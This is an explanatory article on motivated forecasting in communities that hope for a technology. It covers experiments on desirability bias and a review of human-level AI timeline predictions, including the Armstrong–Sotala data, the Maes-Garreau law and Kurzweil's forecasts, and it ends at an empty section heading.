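# Motivated forecasting in communities that want a technology to arrive

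## What motivated forecasting is and how it can be detected

Motivated forecasting occurs when what a forecaster wants, owns or identifies with shifts the probability or date they state. It is a special case of motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for thinking that leans toward a conclusion the thinker already prefers. The subject comes up wherever a community hopes for a technology, because the people who know most about the technology and forecast it most often tend to be interested forecasters, meaning they gain or lose money, status or purpose depending on whether others believe the forecast or whether it comes true. Readers have reason to be suspicious of these forecasters but not to ignore them, since they may also have better information than anyone else.

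In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a long-standing enthusiast for machine intelligence, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges conversing with it by text would be unable to tell it from a person. The date may well turn out to be right, or even too late. But if a reader at the time thought it too early, Kurzweil's hopes would be one of at least five possible explanations, and several of the others could have led someone without those hopes to the same date.

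### Five explanations for one early date

The obvious candidate explanation for motivated forecasting is desirability bias, which means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Forecasters with this bias sincerely believe the dates they give, but they would believe later dates if they wanted the technology less.

People who already expect a technology to arrive soon are more likely to join the field, so its members' forecasts lean early even if none of them reasons badly. Someone who thought in 1980 that thinking machines were three centuries away had little reason to spend a career on them. A simple numerical model can estimate how many years earlier this self-selection makes the field's forecasts.

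Publication bias also skews the visible sample of forecasts, because people state and repeat striking forecasts more often than dull ones. AI Impacts, which collects and studies forecasts of human-level AI, describes several ways this happens in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People who expect such AI within ten years are more concerned about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more. If ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 have much reason to mention it. One dataset of AI forecasts recorded the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but included no prediction by Kapor, though both men had committed themselves. To estimate the size of these effects, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which reach people who had no urge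 to publish. The surveys gave later medians, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate".

Strategic overstatement is claiming more than one believes in order to win money, staff or attention. The forecaster gives the audience one date and plans around another. Surveys are usually anonymous, so they probably remove some overstatement as well as the publication bias, and the gap of under a decade has to include both effects. Kurzweil's willingness to bet is slight evidence that he is not overstating, although a public bet also brings publicity.

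Finally, the date may look early only to outsiders. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge the speed of AI progress, gives the example of the human genome. In 1990 biochemists set themselves 15 years to transcribe it, having completed one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace the job would have taken thousands of years, but they were counting on exponential growth in computing speed, and they finished in 13. Anyone who extrapolated in a straight line would have attributed the scientists' date to enthusiasm rather than expertise. Underestimating exponential growth is a well-documented error among detached observers. Meikle also proposed that people who dislike what fast progress would bring, such as mass unemployment, tend to reject the idea that it is coming. If so, desirability bias can make a forecast too late as easily as too early.

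The five causes respond differently when someone changes the conditions of the forecast:

| Cause | Pay for accuracy, or ask in private | Survey the whole field, not only volunteers | Give randomly chosen outsiders a stake | Score the forecasts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability bias | Little change | Still early | Their dates move earlier | Too early, most of all where the evidence was ambiguous |
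| Self-selection | No change | Still early | No change | Too early on average, newcomers as much as veterans |
| Publication bias | No change | Dates move later | No change | Published forecasts too early, unpublished ones less so |
| Strategic overstatement | Dates move later | Later, if answers are anonymous | Public dates move earlier, private ones stay put | Public dates too early, private plans nearer the mark |
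| Real expertise | No change | Still earlier than outsiders | No change | Insiders beat outsiders |

Desirability bias and self-selection are the hardest pair to separate in practice. In both cases, members of the field want the technology and expect it soon, even in an anonymous survey that pays for accuracy. The difference is whether the wanting or the expecting came first. The clean way to find out is to randomly assign people an outcome to want and see whether their forecasts change. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly with playing cards and small sums of money.

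### Identity apart from hope

A community can influence its members' forecasts through hope. A person may also give an early date because her group gives that date, and because she would lose something by giving a later one.

Dissent is socially risky partly because people infer what a forecaster supports from what she predicts, as a post by SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes. The inference is often correct, but it can be wrong, since party supporters quite commonly voice pessimism about their own party's chances. A researcher who tells her colleagues "forty years" when they all say "five" may sound as though she has left the cause, whatever she privately hopes.

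Loyalty can influence people's bets even without an audience. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, 2016) studied emotional hedging, which means betting on an outcome one dreads so that the winnings offset some of the disappointment if it happens. People were markedly reluctant to do this when it meant betting against their preferred presidential candidate or their baseball, football, basketball or hockey team. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, the researchers ran six tests and controlled for wishful thinking, the size of the rewards, superstition and moral aversion. The bettors were reluctant because they were protecting an important part of their identity, not because they were optimistic.

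Being assigned to an arbitrary team can be enough to make people more optimistic about its chances. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) describe an experiment showing this in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, their review of research on desire and expectation. The psychologist Price split participants into two arbitrary teams for a dart-throwing contest. Everyone threw one dart while the rest watched, and then the participants estimated the chances of randomly chosen pairs of opponents. They rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side did, even though there was no prize. The result reflects desire as well as group identity, because joining a team presumably makes people want it to win, and Krizan and Windschitl count it as an indirect test of desire. The hedging experiments better separate identity from desire.

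Loyalty to a group can lead members to predict an outcome that none of them wants. In a group that has formed around an approaching catastrophe, predicting an early date shows loyalty, so members who dread the event have much the same social reasons to repeat that date as enthusiasts have to repeat theirs. Anonymity should remove the social penalty for dissent, but it may do little to reduce the influence of loyalty if members are signalling it to themselves.

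### Experiments on desire alone

Much later work starts from Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. As Krizan and Windschitl summarise it, people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can build a reasonable justification from the information at hand. For example, people who do badly on a test rate it as less valid, and people find a research claim less convincing when it is bad news for their own health or prospects.

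Kunda's evidence for this was strong, but most of it concerned judgments that nobody would ever check. A forecaster usually knows that events will show whether he was right, and he may not care to be wrong and disappointed on the same day. Krizan and Windschitl therefore warned against assuming that forecasts bend as easily as opinions do. (A forecast for thirty years ahead loses most of this protection.)

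Outside the laboratory, people tend to expect the outcomes they prefer. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But expectations may instead shape preferences, as people come to support whoever they think will win, or a third factor may influence both. Similarly, a person can grow fond of a technology because she already expects it to arrive.

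In 1951, Marks showed children packs of playing cards with a known share of picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. With some packs a picture card won a point, and with others it lost one. When only a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The bias was smaller in adults when Irwin repeated the game with undergraduates in 1953. They expected the marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

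Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments of this kind. Across 12 samples and 841 adults, the odds of predicting the marked card were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was not, enough to turn an even split of predictions into about 69 to 31. In experiments where participants gave a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes or no, the pooled effect was 0.01, essentially zero on a scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. About half of those individual results pointed toward pessimism. For contests with less obvious odds, such as the dart game, there were only five usable samples, with an average effect of 0.20.

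Several of the null results come from Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*. They showed people two-coloured grids and jars of beads and asked for the probability of drawing one colour. People who stood to gain if that colour was drawn gave no higher probabilities than people who stood to lose. When participants read short stories about rivals, such as firms bidding for a contract, they did not think a rival was more likely to win when the story made it more appealing. A slight effect appeared when participants would themselves receive a prize if a given contestant won. There was again no effect when participants would receive a prize if the Dow Jones average made a large weekly move, and were also rewarded for accurately judging how likely such a move was.

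Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire affects which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people infer from a fixed set of evidence. If that is right, laboratory experiments understate the danger for technology forecasts, because enthusiasts collect their own evidence, reading the encouraging papers and remembering the demonstrations that worked.

What looks like wishful thinking may instead be an effect of attention. In *Predicting World Cup Results* (2007), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a particular football team won its next match. These people rated the team's chances higher than did people who were promised money if the opponent won. But in a follow-up, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering any money, and people rated that team's chances higher too. *Predicting World Cup Results* therefore leaves open whether the promise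 of money worked through desire or through attention. Enthusiasts focus heavily on their technology, so attention alone could lead them to predict its arrival too early.

### Football fans and payment for accuracy

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, objected that a few dollars may be too little to create a strong desire. They instead studied fans of American professional football, who had strong desires, good information and constant feedback. Fans predicted the results of the coming games every week of the 17-week 2008 season. The researchers paid them up to $3.50 a week depending on their accuracy, with a $50 prize for the week's best forecaster. The analysis covers the 386 people who answered in at least 14 weeks.

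The fans' favourite teams won exactly half of their games on average, but the fans predicted wins 69% of the time. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and 16 points more likely after controlling for the bookmakers' forecast, the actual result, the team's strength and the fan's familiarity with it. Their optimism also rose in weeks when they wanted the win more. It was greatest in close games, and fans picked their team about 70% of the time when it had an even chance of winning. The fans weren't randomly assigned their teams, so the evidence that desire caused their optimism depends on these controls, but it's hard to think of another explanation for why a fan's optimism would change with desire from week to week.

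Massey and colleagues distinguish bias, which is how much too high predictions are on average, from discrimination, which is how well predictions track differences between cases. A weather forecaster who predicts the annual average temperature every day has no bias and no discrimination. Over four months of results, the fans' discrimination improved for games involving their own team, but their bias was as strong at the end as after the first month. By analogy, a well-informed enthusiast might put a technology's milestones in the right order and still date all of them too early.

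In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether fans believed their predictions or were only showing loyalty. They asked 770 fans to pick the winner of a single game, involving either the fan's own team or teams the fan had no strong feelings about. A correct answer earned a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50. Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81.0% picked their team when $5 was at stake and 75.7% did when $50 was at stake, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

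Some of those teams were in fact the better side, so the researchers also compared the partisans with neutral fans. In the $50 group, supporters of the weaker team were still much less likely than neutrals to pick the stronger one. The same was true of the 313 people whom the researchers classed as true believers. These participants said they genuinely believed their prediction, put its probability above 50%, expected to be more surprised if it failed than if it came true, and reported the highest possible motivation to be accurate. Simmons and Massey concluded that the optimism was mostly real, though a small share of fans made predictions they did not quite believe.

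One would expect this result from desirability bias but not from strategic overstatement. Loyalty could also explain it, however. A fan who predicts his own team's defeat collects $50 if it loses, which makes the prediction an emotional hedge, and Morewedge and colleagues found that people refuse such hedges for reasons of identity. Paying for accuracy is therefore good at exposing claims people make only because being wrong has no consequences, but less good at distinguishing hope from loyalty. Fifty dollars is also far less than a company founder may gain by overstating, so the football results are weak evidence of how common strategic overstatement is when large sums depend on it.

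### Studies since 2020

Recent experiments using tasks other than playing cards have mostly confirmed that desire shifts yes-or-no predictions. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022) assigned each student to the blue or the yellow team, then raced pairs of toy cars down a sloping board. The students could inspect the cars, whose looks gave real clues to their speed. In a second set-up, two robots competed over coloured grids. Desire affected predictions in every study, with a combined effect of 1.11 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The effect was bigger when the two contestants looked evenly matched. The researchers had also expected more wishful thinking on courses full of bumps and obstacles, where chance played a larger part. They found no sign of this with the cars and only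 a small effect with the robots.

The split between predictions and probabilities has held up as well. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, tossed a coin to decide which team's victory in a college basketball game would earn each of 269 students a candy bar. They then showed the students six minutes of the game, stopping the video with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of students named their own, but only 48.9% did when asked which team was more likely to win, even though both questions offered the same two answers. Park and colleagues think that people hear a request for a prediction as an invitation to follow a hunch, whereas "more likely" directs them to the evidence. They mention a parallel from the oil industry, where many experts predicted that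 a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30%. The same person can therefore say both "it will happen by 2030" and "I give it 30% by 2030".

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants tried to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, particularly when the images were ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy helped only where extra effort could clear up the ambiguity. Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when the patterns could bring a monetary gain instead, and they see negative emotion as an important driver of the effect. This suggests that wishful thinking is less of a concern in people who would merely enjoy a new technology than in people who count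 on it to save them from something.

A field study of sports betting found a similar effect. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Donkor and several colleagues had nearly 800 people in Kenya and 1,600 in the United Kingdom place almost 40,000 bets on English Premier League matches in the 2021–22 season. Fans rated their own team's chances 10% to 18% higher than those of other teams, even when shown professional odds, and bet 20% more on their own team.

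Russo and Corbin (2016) argue in *Not by desire alone* that, besides being swayed by desire itself, people adjust a prediction to agree with their preference because they like their beliefs to be consistent. Wanting something while thinking it unlikely is uncomfortable, and raising the estimate is one way to relieve the discomfort.

### How large the effect is

Desire shifts devoted fans' yes-or-no predictions about close games by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. It has no measurable effect when people state the probability of a card draw and can see the odds. For probability judgments about real contests, the average effect is small and the results conflict. The effect shrinks as the evidence becomes one-sided. Windschitl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with trivia questions in which it appeared only when the questions were almost impossibly hard.

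Forecasts of a new technology have most of the features associated with a large effect of desire on prediction. The evidence is ambiguous, no one knows the odds, feedback may take decades, and forecasters choose what to read. But the outcomes in these experiments were minutes or days away. No one has randomly assigned people to hope for a technology and then waited twenty years to check their forecasts, and the football data provide no way to convert percentage points into years of error. The experiments make it likely that desire biases some technology forecasts, but measuring how much requires studying the forecasts themselves.

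### Three checks on a real forecast

Real forecasters already have desires about the outcome, so evidence of motivated forecasting has to come from their forecasting record. Three checks can find most of the evidence available there.

One thing to check is who had a stake in the outcome. Money is the easiest stake to see, but people can also have a stake through their career, reputation, friendships or hope of living longer. Some have a stake in the technology's failure. A stake alone doesn't prove that a forecast was motivated, as the genome biologists' 15-year plan shows, so the informative comparison is between people with a stake and people without one who answered the same question at about the same time.

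Another source of evidence is a record of what forecasters said in advance, in their own words, with the date, the definition of the thing forecast, and the probability if they gave one. Memory is a poor substitute because people repeat the spectacular hits and misses and forget the rest, which creates the same kind of distortion as publication bias. The record should include people who predicted that the technology would not arrive by a given date. It should also include what people did, since their actions can imply a different forecast from the one they stated, as when a founder promises a product in two years but signs a ten-year research budget.

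The last is the outcome, which is the only evidence that can distinguish expertise from the other four causes. One outcome seldom settles much, because an event given a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. The direction of the errors over many forecasts is better evidence. If people with a stake keep predicting dates that are too early while disinterested people err in both directions, something is biasing the first group toward early dates, and the private record may show whether they believed them. If the people with a stake are more accurate, their enthusiasm was no reason to discount their forecasts. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is unusually easy to check because it has two named opponents, a written claim and a deadline of 2029.

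## Predictions of human-level AI since the 1950s

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect predictions about AI. They searched the literature and found 257 made between 1950 and 2012. Most gave no date for AI's arrival, since the collection included claims such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies.

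Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 predictions that did give a date. By AI they meant a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, which is roughly what people now call AGI. Few forecasters had given a year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI, so Stuart Armstrong read extracts and reduced each statement to a single date. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. If someone had dated only a child-like AI or a superhuman one, he used that date unchanged. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though people who say these things probably mean much the same.

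Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and often differed by fifty years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction.

### The comparison of experts with non-experts

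Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts of when AI would arrive looked just like non-experts', and concluded that expertise had no visible benefit. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). If expertise doesn't help, an early date from an insider deserves no more trust than one from a journalist.

That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public version of the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The 62 "experts" were almost certainly the entries labelled "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a forecaster arrived at a date. The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The comparison therefore counted AI researchers who offered a model or an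 argument as non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

Both men accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that their wider conclusion survived because experts still disagreed enormously, many of the experts' past predictions had failed, and psychologists have found that people seldom develop expertise at tasks like forecasting AI, where feedback comes late or never. This is good evidence against trusting any single expert's date, but it doesn't show that every group of experts was equally uninformed, since a group whose members disagree widely can still be closer to the truth on average than another group.

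Armstrong then redid the comparison using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years out, but only 8% of AGI researchers' predictions were. The samples were tiny, but they did not support the claim that all groups forecast alike.

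### A horizon that moves with the calendar

After the correction, predictions still clustered about twenty years ahead in every group except "everyone else". One popular explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make forecasters' work seem important and far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can call them wrong. That would make the date a strategic overstatement, though perhaps a half-conscious one.

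The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his predicted date during his career. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. Luke Muehlhauser traced these and many other early forecasts to their original sources in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

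A forecaster whose date keeps moving isn't necessarily dishonest, however. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time passes. Suppose someone gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Her median date is 20 years away in 1960, and if AI hasn't arrived by 1980, it is still 20 years away. She should lower the 3.4% somewhat as years pass without AI, unless she sees progress that offsets them. Good's horizon did lengthen, from 16 years to 24, as one would hope if he was learning from disappointment.

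Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the whole set. Because the two looked alike, they inferred that recent forecasts probably shared the errors of the failed ones. AI Impacts objected that forecasts with shorter horizons fail sooner. If forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had divided evenly between dates 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, the failures by 2005 would include two ten-year forecasts for every twenty-year one and no thirty-year forecasts, even though forecasters' habits had not changed. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter horizons than the full set. If the two look the same, later forecasters must have been giving shorter horizons than earlier ones.

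AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years away. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until the predicted arrival was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so this is weak evidence about the long run. All six predictions from before 1980 had shorter timelines than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time.

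Those six forecasters weren't typical of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Only 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications made no forecast of human-level AI, and the doubters who spoke up seldom gave a date. At a 1961 discussion, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky make several bold bets and asked how long he would have to wait to see them settled. Other doubters called AI impossible, so they too gave no date for the database. One of the most notorious early dates may not be real. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it.

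The later predictions in the collection also come from a narrow group of people. About 70% of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned version come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, whose contractors searched for the predictions. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from another social network, such as the machine learning community, might have found quite different forecasts. The twenty-year cluster could therefore partly reflect a habit shared by people who talked to each other.

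### The Maes-Garreau law

Twenty-odd years is also about as long as a forecaster in late middle age can expect to live. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and expected this to become possible just before they would otherwise die. For a talk in 1993, she plotted public predictions of this "uploading" against the year each forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched in every case. Maes did not publish the talk or keep the data.

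Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, stated the observation as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on the blog The Technium. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope attached to other technologies. Kelly worded the law in its weak version, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The strong version, closer to what Maes described, is that they cluster near the end of that lifetime. Kelly also charted predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would change the world beyond imagining. About half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, and only on Kelly's assumption that everyone would live to 100.

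The MIRI collection allowed a better test. Armstrong (2012) published an early analysis online, *AI timeline predictions*, and Sotala added figures on lifespans in the discussion beneath it. Assuming that people live to 80, Sotala found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime, or 19 of 46 when he counted each person only once. Both are just under half, so even the weak version fails if "most" means a majority. A majority would have been poor evidence of wishful thinking anyway, because anyone under sixty who predicts AI in twenty years, for whatever reason, is predicting it within their own lifetime.

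Sotala tested the strong version on 37 predictions and found that 6 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The rest ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after. In the published paper, 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years.

A cleaner test is to correlate forecasters' ages with the number of years until they expect AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would bring the predicted arrival a year closer, and the correlation would be near −1. AI Impacts measured it at −0.017, effectively zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, and treats this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI forecasts.

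AI Impacts itself raises the most obvious objection to that conclusion: human-level AI does not in itself save anyone's life. A person afraid of dying has more reason to predict an early date for uploading, and Maes's lost data concerned uploading. But the believers Kelly described thought that the first superhuman AI would quickly be persuaded to invent uploading, so they at least had a reason to want AI before they died.

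The age test can also miss a bias that is the same at every age. If hope made a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old each give a date ten years too early, the correlation would still be zero. In so small a sample, a few forecasts of a century or more can also obscure a correlation. Even a positive result would have been ambiguous. Kelly suggested that people struggle to picture the world after their death and so place any future they can imagine before it, which would produce the same pattern without hope. The evidence counts against the idea that forecasters choose dates to fall within their own lifetimes, but it does not rule out wishful thinking in general.

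### AGI researchers and their colleagues

A forecaster's field predicted the date they gave for human-level AI much better than their age did. To compare fields, AI Impacts first removed from the collection survey summaries, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions. For each prediction in the resulting set, it recorded the year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not.

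Among predictions of human-level AI made since 2000, the 13 from AGI researchers had a median of 2033, and the 16 from other AI researchers had a median of 2051. The median was about 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six other people. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty.

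With samples this small, adding or dropping one or two people could move a median by years. One person sorted most of the predictors into groups, quickly, using his knowledge of the fields and some web searches, and he probably already knew some of the predicted dates. The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had simply made theirs earlier. But Kruel's interviews show an even wider gap. He asked everyone roughly the same questions, and the median prediction was 2031 among AGI researchers and 2062 among other AI researchers. Publication bias can't easily explain that gap, although some of his interviews are also in the main dataset.

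The gap matters because some groups make more predictions than others. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 and were the target of about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded. The date in a headline about what "experts" expect could therefore shift by almost two decades depending on how many of them worked on AGI.

### A worked model of self-selection

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that self-selection alone would make AGI researchers' forecasts too early. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, gives a sense of the size of this effect.

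Suppose that many potential AGI researchers have the same information and reason equally well, but differ in how optimistic they are by temperament. Their forecasts follow a bell curve centered on the correct date, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If only the most optimistic tenth enter the field, their forecasts will be about 17.5 years too early on average, because the top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.755 standard deviations from the middle. This bias comes entirely from who enters the field, and neither bad reasoning nor twenty years of working there adds to it.

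The people who stayed out lean late, but only by about two years, because removing a tenth of the pool barely changes the average of the rest. The full gap between the two groups is about 19.5 years. It is close to the 18 years that AI Impacts observed, but that is no evidence for the model, since other inputs give very different answers:

| Share of the pool that enters | Leanings vary by 5 years | Leanings vary by 10 years | Leanings vary by 20 years |
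|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic half | 4 years early | 8 years early | 16 years early |
| Most optimistic tenth | 9 years early | 17.5 years early | 35 years early |
| Most optimistic hundredth | 13 years early | 27 years early | 53 years early |

The model also assumes that optimism alone decides who enters a field, but people also enter because of a good teacher or a job offer. If a person's optimism had a correlation of only 0.3 with whatever decides entry, the 17.5 years would shrink to about 5.

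The most important assumption is that the pool's forecasts are right on average. The model gives only the difference between the field's forecasts and those of the pool it was drawn from. If the pool's forecasts were on average 17.5 years too late, the same selection would make the field's forecasts right on average.

### Why expertise could produce the same gap

Grace considered two other explanations for the AGI researchers' early dates. The researchers might suffer from the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, or they might know more than the other groups. If human-level AI were close, the people working directly on it would learn this first, other AI researchers later, and the public last. The groups' forecasts would then fall in the order that AI Impacts found.

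Grace looked for a way to use the spread of dates within each group to distinguish between the explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten every forecast by the same fraction, such as half. Selection should make the AGI researchers' forecasts resemble those of the most optimistic AI researchers. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule out some dates altogether. But these patterns would look much alike on a graph, and all of them roughly fitted the data. Still, Grace found it hard to imagine that selection contributed nothing.

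AI Impacts went further and judged that forecasts from AI and AGI researchers were probably too early by "roughly decades". It saw several reasons to expect a bias toward early dates and few to expect one toward late dates, and thought expertise could push either way. It attributed most of the error to the smaller, more optimistic group because, as the worked model shows, selection hardly changes the typical forecast among people who stay out. But outsiders can predict dates that are too late for reasons unrelated to selection, such as the straight-line extrapolation in Meikle's genome example, and AI Impacts gave this possibility little weight.

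### What a two-decade discount would have done

All of these forecasts were at least fourteen years old by late 2026, old enough to assess the advice. A reader in 2015 who added twenty years to the AGI researchers' median of 2033, to correct for their enthusiasm, would have expected human-level AI in 2053. In 2026 that date was still 27 years away, while the uncorrected date was only seven years away.

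No AI yet matches people at nearly all cognitive work, so neither date can be scored, but later forecasts show how informed opinion has moved. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, repeating questions from similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Those dates were 45, 38 and 24 years away when the surveys were done, so the forecast date has stopped receding. A reader who had added twenty years to the 2016 survey's date would have expected 2081, but the researchers' date moved 14 years earlier.

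Other methods have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, about where the AGI researchers' median had been since before 2013.

The discount treated the whole gap between the AGI researchers' forecasts and their colleagues' as bias. More detached forecasts have since moved toward those of the AGI researchers, so at least some of the gap probably reflected information. This agreement doesn't prove the AGI researchers right, because the newer methods may share an error and thirteen people could match them by chance.

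The same twenty-year discount would have been far too small for the pioneers' forecasts. It would have moved Good's 1962 forecast from 1978 to 1998, which was still much too early. No fixed number of years could have corrected the forecasts of both generations of enthusiasts.

Wrongly discounting a forecast can make a reader underestimate the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the reader of 2015 treated her date as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. Centred on 2033, the curve gives a 42% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Centred on 2053, it gives 6%, low enough that she might not have prepared for it at all. Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty dramatically, not moving the date. If she had moved the date to 2053 but also widened the standard deviation to 25 years, she would still have had an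 18% chance to plan for.

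## Transhumanists on the singularity, life extension and cryonics

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, above all ageing and death. Some expect medicine to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. Others hope to upload their minds, or expect a superhuman AI to work out how to prevent ageing and death after the singularity. Those who fear that these technologies will come too late for them can pay for cryonics, in which a company preserves a person's body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that someone can one day revive them.

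Transhumanists who misjudge when a technology will arrive may, in their view, lose centuries of life, while an investor who makes the same mistake loses money. If wishful thinking is strongest in people who face a threat, as Engelmann and colleagues' experiments suggest, transhumanists should be prone to it. The Maes-Garreau law, one attempt to describe this bias, did poorly when tested on forecasts of human-level AI. Transhumanists have also predicted dates for many advances in computing and medicine, and enough of those dates have passed to grade the predictions.

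### The law behind Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil has left the longest such record. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, with well over a hundred specific claims for 2009 alone. He knew the computer industry firsthand, having invented a reading machine for the blind and developed commercial speech recognition.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2010) explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the capacity and price-performance of any information technology grow exponentially. A particular method, such as vacuum-tube computing, eventually stops improving. Its limits push researchers to find a replacement, in this case the transistor, and the overall growth continues. A technology that doubles in power every year becomes about a thousand times as powerful in ten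 years and a million times in twenty.

Kurzweil began collecting data on these trends around 1980 because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing and wanted his own products to suit the world they would be sold in. That gave him a good reason to be accurate, but he also had reasons to be persuasive. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie pointed to Kurzweil's bestselling books, his speaking fees and Singularity University, which he had co-founded and which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in exponential technologies.

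### Who graded the predictions

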